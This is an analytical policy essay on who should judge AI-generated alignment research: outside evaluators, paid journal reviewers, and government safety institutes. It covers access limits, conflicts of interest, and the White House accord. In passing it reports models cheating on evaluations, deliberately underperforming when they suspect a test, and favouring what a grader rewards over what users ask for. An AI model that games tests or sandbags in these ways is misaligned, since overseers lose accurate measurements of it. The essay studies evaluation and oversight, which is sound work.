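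Apollo can publish its conclusions and explain the limits on its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Readers could therefore get a clear conclusion with only part of the evidence for it. These terms are still better than those of the summer pilot, under which the evaluators could not disclose the redactions.

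### Objections and replies

Critics of the November agreements complain mainly about access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Zvi adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate.

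OpenAI replies that the assessors will see the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are testing. It adds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The reply is reasonable for a narrow question, because an assessor of the deception method needs the complete log of experiments more than access to Slack. But the assessor has to know which logs to ask for, and Von Arx argues that employees tell outsiders what the outsiders have missed. A standard could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to give the assessor a full index of relevant experiments to choose from.

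Evaluators' dependence on developers' goodwill is a deeper problem. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, argues that developers' control of access gives them leverage over what evaluators report. METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack provides some direct evidence of this. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They told readers that fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had shaped some of their drafting and redaction decisions, Reuters reports. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

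Depending on invitations for access has not stopped the evaluators from publishing embarrassing findings about both the attack and the monitoring system, and they stand by their findings. This dependence probably has more influence on choices that readers cannot see, such as which question to pursue when time is short or how strongly to word an uncertain concern. Evaluators would have less reason to worry about being invited back if a law or a long contract gave them a right to the access they need.

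Social ties raise a similar concern. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR answers that it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, but this doesn't address friendships, shared opinions or future jobs. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out that assessors may also hold shares in a developer they used to work for, or later join one they have assessed. The field is already small, and excluding everyone with such ties would remove many of the people who understand the research. Requiring people to disclose shareholdings and to wait before moving between developers and assessors seems more practical.

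Working relationships can matter as much as personal ones. Apollo and OpenAI have studied OpenAI's anti-scheming training together, so Apollo may now assess methods that it helped to examine. That work also gave Apollo expertise that few outsiders have, and it produced some unwelcome results. One study found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader will reward over what users ask for. Even so, a standard should probably bar anyone who worked on a method from deciding whether a result about that method passes.

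Finally, an evaluator can give a company credibility that the evidence does not justify. The public may remember that METR or Apollo was involved and forget how little it could check. In the worst case, the burden of proof shifts from the developer to outsiders, who have to show that a model is dangerous. Evaluators can answer that without them the public would know even less, and that a law requiring outside review will need organisations that already know how to do it. Both sides have a point, and whether a report misleads people depends heavily on its wording. "We found no problem in the three tests that OpenAI let us run" is less likely to mislead than "independently assessed".

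### Who pays the evaluators

Direct payment is the simplest arrangement, and it funds large teams. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free use of its models, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. A rule against payment for favourable findings is necessary, but an assessor may still hope for another contract. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron and earning millions from it in consulting fees. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence that auditors respond to such incentives.

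Philanthropic funding lets evaluators work without being paid by the developers they evaluate. METR relies on funding from outside the industry, and Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot. But donations are unpredictable, and the criticism of METR shows that donors' connections can attract suspicion. An evaluator that depends on one or two foundations may also hesitate to reach conclusions those foundations would dislike, although foundations rarely have as large a financial stake in a particular model as its developer does.

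Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025, they estimated this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set qualifications for assessors, choose and pay them, and rotate those who work with a single company. Anthropic plans to invest at least $200 million a year in the Accenture partnership, so a fund of the proposed size might not cover embedded teams on that scale.

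The pooled fund is closest to the system that worked in Gujarat, which also took the choice of auditor away from the plants. The choice of assessor may matter as much as the source of the money, because a developer that pays into a pool but still picks its own assessor can avoid the strict ones. Companies can also put pressure on a pool if they can all reduce their contributions at once, which is a reason to fix the contribution formula for several years.

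### A developer's rules for its assessors

OpenAI has also published guidance for outside evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), which asks them to state exactly which claim a test supports. The playbook distinguishes claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how it compares with other models. Each needs a different "harness", the software that gives the model its tools, memory and chances to retry. A test of what a model can do should use the strongest credible harness, whereas a comparison should normally hold the setup constant.

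The playbook also lists ways a score can mislead. A model may cheat, refuse the task, or have seen the answer in its training data. The task may be broken, or the model may deliberately underperform because it recognises a test. METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon, for example, fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers excluded the cheating. When Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance, the model still answered correctly, but it showed at least moderate signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of the samples.

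Most of this is good advice, and some of it could make OpenAI's models look more dangerous. The playbook warns that weak testing underestimates what a model can do. It cites a UK AISI test in which a tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A developer that cared only about appearing safe would have little reason to encourage evaluators to use more compute, although showing that a model is capable also helps to sell it.

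OpenAI's interests are more visible in the choice of harness. The company asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline on its models through Codex, its own coding agent, and suggests the open-source version of Codex as one possible shared harness for comparing systems. The baseline makes sense because many customers will use the models that way. But comparing systems through Codex could favour OpenAI, much as software built for Claude probably put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage in the 2025 exercise.

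The playbook's main limitation for alignment research, stated in a footnote, is that it does not try to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment. It covers two of the five parts of an acceptance standard, the claim and the evidence. It sets no threshold, does not say what a developer may do with a result that passes, and attaches no consequence to failure. OpenAI hopes the recommendations will inform national and international standards, so it matters that someone else writes the missing parts.

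### What evaluators could write themselves

Evaluators have already written some rules of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to answer the question being studied. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. AEF-1 helps readers decide how much to trust an evaluation, but it does not set criteria for whether a piece of alignment research is good enough to rely on.

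METR has gone further by designing an assessment and taking it to several developers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies. The report states that, except where noted, the companies removed no information important to its conclusions. A developer sees only its own research in this detail, but an evaluator that works with four can ask them all for the same evidence and notice when one offers less.

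Evaluators would be especially good at keeping held-out tests. If METR or Apollo wrote the final deception test and held it themselves, the developer's researchers and agents couldn't tune a method to it. If the model were secret, the developer would still have to run the test on its own computers, so the two would need an agreement that prevents the developer's staff and agents from reading the questions. OpenAI already gives some assessors access to early models without retaining the assessors' data, which suggests such an agreement is feasible.

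Letting evaluators set the threshold is harder to justify. They can estimate the chance that a method fails, but they have no better claim than a developer's researchers to decide how much risk the public should bear. They also have interests of their own, because an organisation that sells a test gains when a standard requires it. Nor can evaluators make anyone comply. If Apollo demanded stronger evidence than OpenAI wanted to provide, OpenAI could decline to renew the agreement and look for a less demanding assessor, unless it had already bound itself to continue or a government required it to.

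## Are there enough qualified judges outside the developers?

Even with full access to developers' systems, independent evaluators would need enough skilled people to use it. They probably have enough to write a standard and check the most important results, but far too few to review everything that AI agents produce. Money is no longer the main obstacle for the best-known evaluator.

### Counting the people

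About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Another 500 did non-technical safety work, up from 100. The author listed the organisations in the field and estimated the staff of each. Some company estimates rely on published research, so they may be too low for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) gives a rough count of the developers' own safety staff. According to a summary of her column in *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 were at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI.

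A reasonable guess is that a few hundred technical researchers work outside those four companies. Only some of them could judge whether a new training method works. Subtracting 373 from 600 gives about 230, but the counts come from different years, and Olson's may include people who work on policy or content moderation. Neither count separates alignment from other safety research.

METR is small for an organisation that several developers and governments rely on. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* put its staff at 30 in April 2026. In October CNBC (2026), citing METR's website, reported fewer than 50 full-time staff. By late November the website listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, plus leadership and policy teams.

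Its funding has grown much faster. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. CNBC reported, from METR's tax filing, that it received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts its share of a single funding package that year at about $17 million, which is more than the filing shows for the whole year.

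METR has struggled to use this money to hire staff. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the problem was a shortage of talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR had about 35 employees at the time and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. At that salary, $71 million would pay for about 140 researcher-years, before any spending on computing.

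Other organisations are growing too, though mostly in related work. Vals AI and Epoch AI, for example, don't specialise in judging alignment research. Vals AI, which tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, CNBC reports. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, received $22.7 million in general support in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

Governments partly depend on the same evaluators. UK AISI helps fund METR, which has a contract to advise the EU's AI Office on loss-of-control risks. Founders Pledge, which directs donations to nonprofits, claims that the AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce its safety standards and that nonprofits are filling in. It was arguing for funding that work, so it had a reason to emphasise the gap. Still, counting evaluators' and governments' experts separately would count some people twice.

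### What else a judge needs

Experts need to see the evidence to judge it. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR used Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews to study whether the company's progress was speeding up. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

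In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that withholding details made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He may be right, but a university statistician who is able to assess METR's reasoning still has to take much of it on trust. When important methods are unpublished, the number of possible judges depends on how many people the developer gives access to them.

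Close access also requires a lot of staff. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Extending the arrangement to Google, Meta and OpenAI would bring the total to 24 people, almost as many as METR's whole technical staff.

Short deadlines make the shortage worse. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days but got four. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research said evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. To respond that quickly, an evaluator must either keep staff free or take them off other work.

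Repeating an experiment can also be expensive. Epoch AI received a $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, the grant would pay for 15 of Chen and colleagues' week-long runs, each on a model far smaller than a frontier model.

### When only the original authors can judge

Sometimes the best judge of a result is someone who has already tried to answer the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

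The outcome of these two cases suggests that checking whether the code runs would have missed what the authors objected to. Few outsiders could have judged the work in their place, since nobody else had worked through the same unpublished problem. However, two cases can't establish how often AI research fails, and authors may prefer their own approach to a reasonable alternative.

This kind of judgement is hard to obtain because each test needs a finished paper that the agents cannot have seen and authors with time to read an AI-written version of their own work. Once the paper is public, later models may learn its results in training. Such tests would therefore be most useful for deciding which agents to trust with a given kind of research, and much less useful for approving individual results.

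### A journal with paid reviewers

Academic reviewers could fill part of the shortage of qualified judges. The planned Alignment journal would pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review and about $3,000 in total per paper. Under one proposed schedule, a reviewer would earn $600 for a standard-quality review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week before the four-week deadline. An excellent review delivered two weeks early would earn the reviewer $1,500 if they also wrote a public assessment of the paper.

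This "reviewer abstract" would describe a paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats. For someone applying an acceptance standard, it would be much more useful than knowing only that the paper was published, because it could show which of the paper's claims the evidence supports. However, authors who can't accept the wording may withdraw the paper, in which case the journal publishes nothing. The harshest assessments, which other developers might most need to see, could therefore stay private.

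The alignment journal also plans to let authors, reviewers and editors use AI freely, but would make them responsible for any AI errors they repeat and require reviewers to disclose their use of AI. The organisers expect to give reviewers an AI-written report only after they have submitted their own, so that it doesn't influence their first impression. An acceptance standard could adopt the same order.

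However, the journal has serious limits as a judge of results like the deception method. It emphasises conceptual understanding over raising benchmark scores, and it does not plan to publish replications at first. A paper on when honesty tests predict behaviour in larger models would suit it better. Government researchers, including those at UK AISI, mostly could not accept the payments but could direct the money to charity. A developer that wants to keep a method secret has no reason to submit it.

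### Reviewing at the speed of agents

Journal review is also slow and expensive compared with automated research. Chen and colleagues' agents produced 1,601 methods, about 160 for each failure, and took at most 48 hours per failure. During one four-week review, a team of five agents could complete 14 more rounds and produce over 2,000 more methods. Reviewing all 1,601 methods at the journal's rate would cost about $4.8 million, while running the agents cost less than $10,000 at $4 an hour.

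A rough calculation shows how much work outside experts could handle:

results judged per year = researchers × share of time spent judging × working days ÷ expert days per result

If 300 outside researchers each spent 10% of a 220-day working year on this, they would provide 6,600 expert days. The days per result below are also guesses, except that the last row combines the length of METR's Anthropic study with a team of six.

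| Type of check | Expert days per result | Results per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two people read the paper quickly | 1 | 6,600 |
| Three people review it thoroughly | 6 | 1,100 |
| A team repeats the experiment and writes a new held-out test | 30 | 220 |
| Six people work inside the developer for 11 weeks | 330 | 20 |

Thoroughly reviewing every method from that study would take about a year and a half of the field's outside review capacity. Not every method needs such a review, though, and reviewing only the ten winners would take 60 days. Someone would still have to search at least a sample of the records of the failed attempts.

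### Ways to stretch the supply

Developers could lend researchers to evaluators. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the systems assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies anyway. Lending researchers is quick and gives evaluators knowledge of unpublished methods, but it also brings a conflict of interest into the evaluator, since the researchers expect to return to the developer. They may also be unable to sell their shares in the developer. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees usually have to wait before they can cash out theirs. The lent researchers could explain methods and suggest tests without voting on whether a result passes.

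Training programmes add people without ties to the developers. Fellowships in AI safety were expected to produce at least 2,000 graduates in 2026, several times the number of technical researchers the field had a year earlier. But METR still couldn't fill its posts, so the field is probably short of experienced researchers. New graduates also need supervision, which takes up those researchers' time, and developers can hire the best graduates afterwards.

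A shared pool of computing power would let more organisations repeat experiments. Someone would then have to decide whose experiments to run, and developers could gain influence over that choice if they supplied the machines. A pool would also do little to help test claims about frontier models unless it were very large and developers shared the models.

Checking a random sample costs much less than checking everything. If an assessor samples a share s of results and m of them are faulty, the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty result is roughly:

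1 − (1 − s)^m

Chen and colleagues eventually found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 runs. A 5% sample, or 80 runs, would have had about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect common problems. But if only one run had involved cheating, the chance would have been 5%, and that run might be the one the developer wanted to use. Sampling also cannot expose a flawed test if the assessor repeats it. Assessors could sensibly sample ordinary results at random and check every result that a developer cites as grounds for release.

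AI-assisted review is the only one of these remedies that could keep pace with agents. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, all 22,977 papers under full review received an AI-written review. The whole process took less than 24 hours and cost under $1 per paper, according to the Alignment journal. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. However, 49.4% of reviewers said the AI missed things a human would catch, and a common complaint was its weak judgement of novelty and significance.

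The survey measured opinions, which may not match how accurate the reviews were. In a separate test, the researchers planted errors in accepted papers, and their system found more of them than a simple prompt did. But the test only covered errors that somebody already knew how to describe, and alignment reviewers also need to catch errors that nobody has thought of.

Some people in the survey worried that reviewers would defer to the AI's opinion and that authors would tailor their papers to get its approval. AI authors could make the second problem worse, because an agent could revise a paper hundreds of times until an AI reviewer approved it. The reviewer may also miss the same errors as the agent. For now, AI review seems best suited to checking code, calculations and missing records, while people decide what the results mean.

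### A few writers and many assessors

Writing a standard takes far fewer people than applying it. If 15 experts each spent two months on a first version, that would total two and a half person-years, which even a field of a few hundred people could spare. The group could include statisticians and safety engineers from other industries. Its members would need to know how alignment tests work and fail, but they could do most of the writing without seeing a developer's secret methods or running large experiments. The shortage of outside experts is therefore a weak reason to let developers write the standard alone.

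A shortage of qualified judges is a good reason to limit what the standard requires of assessors, many of whom don't need to be alignment experts. In the Gujarat experiment, staff from engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings. Machine-learning engineers could similarly rerun an agent's code and compare the scores, and the standard could make this easier by requiring developers to submit working code and complete logs. Experts would then have more time for questions such as whether the deception method will work on a much larger model. If experts can thoroughly check only a couple of hundred results a year, the standard also has to specify which results qualify, starting with those that support the training or release of a frontier model.

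## Should government safety institutes set the standard?

Fifteen experts could write a first version of the standard, but someone has to choose them and give developers a reason to follow it. A government could do both. Its safety institute already employs people who test frontier models, and voters can hold the government responsible for how much risk it accepts on their behalf. But no institute appears to have written an acceptance standard for AI-generated alignment research. The US government, which has the most influence over the leading developers, has mostly left standards to the companies.

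### What the institutes may do

UK AISI is a research organisation inside a government department, and CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department. Neither has a general legal right to inspect a developer's models, so both rely on agreements with the companies. The EU AI Office is part of a regulator, the European Commission, and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
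|---|---|---|---|
| Test models | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | Yes, and it can require access |
| Advise governments and companies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demand information | No | No | Yes |
| Compel a developer to act | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |

Under the Act, the AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers only since August 2026.

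Even the AI Office would probably see the deception method late. The Act mainly concerns models that companies offer in Europe, but a developer decides months before release whether to train with an agent's method. The Office might then see the method as part of the evidence that a finished model is safe enough, and the Act has no rule for judging it.

None of the three bodies appears to have published criteria for accepting alignment research by AI agents. UK AISI's researchers have probably come closest with their paper on automated alignment, but it explains why such research is hard to judge and does not set a standard for accepting it.

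A government can also have more influence than its formal powers suggest. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme for testing frontier models before release. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, argued that it amounted to compulsory licensing. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which carries a disclaimer separating his views from OpenAI's, he wrote that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model. OpenAI was also limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies, apparently at the government's request. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. A developer refused permission under such a system cannot tell what further evidence would change the decision.

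### The network of institutes

The institutes also work together through a network that CAISI set up in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In 2025 several members jointly tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity, mainly to learn how the testing methods affect the results.

This work is less ambitious than setting a standard, but a standard would depend on it. Suppose institutes in Japan and Britain evaluate a method for reducing false answers, using the same deception test on the same model, and one finds a 60% reduction while the other finds 40%. Under a rule requiring a 50% reduction, the method would pass in one country and fail in the other. The institutes would first have to agree on how to prompt the model, how often to repeat each question and how to grade evasive answers. METR's widely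 varying estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much such choices can matter.

Agreement on method still leaves the threshold open. Two laboratories can measure the same 50% reduction and disagree about whether it is enough.

### OpenAI's proposal for international standards

OpenAI wants the institutes to do more. On 21 September 2026 it published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which proposes international technical standards for frontier models. It focuses particularly on alignment research and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more of the work of developing their successors. OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely.

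The proposal gives three reasons for acting internationally. Countries are adopting different rules for evaluation and reporting, each has less reason to act if it has to act alone, and technical expertise is unevenly spread. According to Infocom, a Greek technology publication, the standards would cover:

- measurements of what models can do and how far AI has automated its own development
- assessments of risk and of whether safeguards are adequate
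- rules for human oversight of automated research, including conditions that trigger an immediate review
- common ways to classify, track and report incidents.

The proposal comes closest to an acceptance standard in a line quoted by Business Today, where OpenAI says standards could create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". For the deception method, such a definition might require a held-out test that the agent could not access and a rerun by another team. The proposal also calls for agreed minimum requirements for the rigour of safeguards, which could become thresholds. It does not specify what a developer may do with a result that passes.

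The institutes would help develop the standards through their network. OpenAI names existing bodies in ten countries, including Britain, France, Japan, India and Kenya, and wants the United States to lead. National governments would then decide whether to write the standards into law.

OpenAI says the framework is not meant to license models, review them before release or approve them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports, however, that the standards would not "automatically" create such requirements. The difference matters because a government that can put the standards into law could also make a model's approval depend on them.

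This position looks odd beside OpenAI's other statements that month. Twelve days earlier, Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, had called for mandatory national rules and shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). He also wrote that frontier developers now largely set their own rules and that democratically accountable standards should replace that system.

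The two positions are compatible, because a rule can be binding without requiring approval in advance. Drivers must obey the speed limit, but they don't need police approval before each trip. A law could require developers to meet the evidence standard and punish those that don't. This approach works less well when one violation could cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI also has an interest in this arrangement, since it keeps any government from holding up a release. Its June 2026 blueprint for US law similarly gives CAISI no power to block a release, even though the centre's evaluation of the most capable models would be mandatory. As Zvi notes, it is unclear what should happen if the evaluation suggests a model is too dangerous to deploy.

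A better argument for leaving approval out is that an institute with a small staff could become a bottleneck and might respond by approving results it had barely read. If outside experts can check only a couple of hundred results a year, compulsory approval would have to be limited to very few results.

OpenAI later moved towards firmer conditions. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary published on 1 December, the company now wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each capability threshold before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass, and these details are the most likely to cause disagreement.

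### What would a standard without approval power change?

A published standard would at least let people compare developers. If Anthropic and Google both claimed to have reduced deception in their models, readers could see whether each had used a held-out test and reported its failed attempts. Governments could require compliance with the standard when they buy AI systems, and courts could use it to help decide whether a developer had been careless.

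But a developer could still miss the standard and go ahead. The earlier formula for a developer's risk limit gives a rough idea of when it would. Suppose that relying on a result that fails the standard costs the developer C in lost trust and business, whether or not the result turns out to be faulty. The developer still gains on average from going ahead when:

(1 − p) × B − p × L − C > 0

As before, p is the risk that the result is faulty, and B and L are the developer's gain and loss. With B = 1 and L = 20:

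| Risk that the result is faulty | Average gain before counting C | Penalty needed to change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.16 | More than 0.16 |
| 2.5% | 0.475 | More than 0.475 |
| 0.5% | 0.895 | More than 0.895 |

At a 4% risk, fairly mild embarrassment is enough to deter the company. At 0.5%, the embarrassment has to cancel almost the whole gain, even though the risk is still about five times what society would accept in the same example. A standard without approval power would therefore work best at discouraging the use of clearly weak evidence, and much less well when the risk looks small to the company but is still too high for everyone else.

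The size of C depends on whether anyone finds out, so the standard would need to include a duty to publish whether each important result met it. C is also small if every rival ignores the standard. Similarly, OpenAI argues in its December proposal that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, while under shared rules each company would know what its rivals had to do. Shared rules would help only if companies believed their rivals were complying, and somebody outside the companies would have to check.

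### What governments can offer

The best argument for having government set the threshold is that an elected government has a mandate to choose how much risk the public bears, and people can vote it out. Independent evaluators have no such mandate. Developers gain from a lenient threshold, while a government institute has no model to sell.

Governments are not neutral, though, because they want their own companies to succeed. The White House, for example, has promised to ensure "continued U.S. leadership" in AI. In the formula, a government that fears falling behind another country also gains from accepting a result early. Its interests are still broader than a company's, since its citizens would suffer much of the harm from a faulty result.

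Only a government can force a developer to hand over evidence. An evaluator can ask for the log of failed experiments but can only report a refusal, whereas a regulator with the right powers can fine the company until it complies. Boeing's failure to tell the FAA about an alarming simulator result shows why regulators need such powers, although the FAA's record also shows that they don't help if the agency's managers won't use them.

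OpenAI's June blueprint lists further resources that it says no private company can replicate, such as classified intelligence, expertise in weapons and cyber defence, and secure computing environments. These are a large advantage when an institute tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. They help less with alignment research, because classified intelligence doesn't show whether a training method will make a larger model honest. Secure computers would still be useful, because an institute could use them to test an unreleased model for deception without the developer or its agents seeing the questions.

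Government testing can also form the basis of public standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of the American road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data and sets national standards. Applying this model to alignment is an inference, and it is imperfect because a deception test is only a proxy for what a model would do when the stakes were real, whereas a crash test comes close to measuring the harm people care about.

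### The White House accord

A government can have these advantages and still choose not to set standards. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

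The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole process and makes sure any problems get fixed.

None of these layers sets a standard for how good the evidence has to be. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "functioning as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could therefore confirm that staff follow a developer's rule for accepting alignment research even if the rule is too lenient. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to establish standards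 and best practices, but rivals who write a threshold together all have a reason to keep it low.

Voluntary agreements have some advantages. The government could get six companies to sign one far sooner than Congress could pass a law. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the accord's text also allows for the measures to become law later. By early November, however, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

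Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with the June order, under which officials were to examine models before the public could use them. Within four months, the same administration had moved from advance testing to endorsing "self-policing". A developer planning a months-long training run would struggle to rely on rules that change this quickly.

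### Political control of the American institute

CAISI has also been poorly placed to write a standard. According to Ball, in April 2026 the administration hired a director who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired him within days. He adds that the remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic's Mythos model raised security fears, and could not communicate with other agencies. Chris Fall, the next director, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, took over as acting head.

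In November the centre still had no permanent director. It had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order required federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". It had also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's.

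Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could alter or tone down findings that trouble the industry. Others think closer ties to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

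The risk of interference with an acceptance standard is greatest when a government safety institute makes its judgements in private. If the institute publishes its threshold and its reasons for each decision, outsiders can see when a result passes that would have failed six months earlier. They can't check this if the institute publishes nothing, however good its staff are.

Later appointments gave coordination to political leaders. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The group's stated purpose is to coordinate federal efforts so that America keeps its lead in AI. It is due to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February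 2027 if the deadline is counted from the announcement. The group could commission a standard but so far has no public assignment to write one.

The troubles in the United States don't show that government institutes are generally unsuitable. UK AISI has a much larger budget than its American counterpart and has published research on this problem. But Britain cannot require American developers to follow a British standard. UK AISI also depends on those developers to let it test their new models, so it may hesitate to write a standard they dislike.

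### Rivalry between countries

An international standard could reduce one country's political control, but governments would have to cooperate on a technology in which they compete. In July 2026 Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set accepted standards and provide impartial analysis of risks. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that countries and companies that followed the rules would gain access to the technology. This gives smaller countries a reason to join, but China has much less reason because it has its own developers and may not accept American leadership.

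The Future of AI Innovation Act, which four senators introduced in February 2026, would have the United States form a coalition with its allies to work on AI standards. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that the coalition would exclude China unless China met certain trade conditions.

A standard for alignment research could still be useful without China's participation. Developers in the participating countries could compare evidence, and a sound test for deception works on a model from any country. But each government might worry that a strict threshold would slow its own companies while foreign competitors carried on, so governments will probably find it easier to agree on how to measure deception than on how much of it to tolerate.

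### Could officials write a good standard now?

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026), Ball opposed introducing safety standards for frontier models or testing requirements for AI systems engineered by other AI systems. He noted that the United States had neither at the time. He doubted that policymakers could design them well and thought an attempt would more likely make safety practices worse.

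His argument holds even if officials are diligent and honest. More capable AI will change which safeguards are technically possible, and people will learn more about which ones they want. A rule written too early could therefore force developers to keep running a test that no longer measures anything useful. Anthropic's April study supports this concern, since its agents kept finding exploits that none of the researchers had predicted.

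Ball proposes that private auditors, under public oversight, check whether companies follow their published safety plans. This would catch a developer that ignored its own rules, but not one whose rules were too weak. Ball can reply that nobody yet knows the right rules, but that includes the developers, who write their own rules and have a reason to resolve the uncertainty in their favour.

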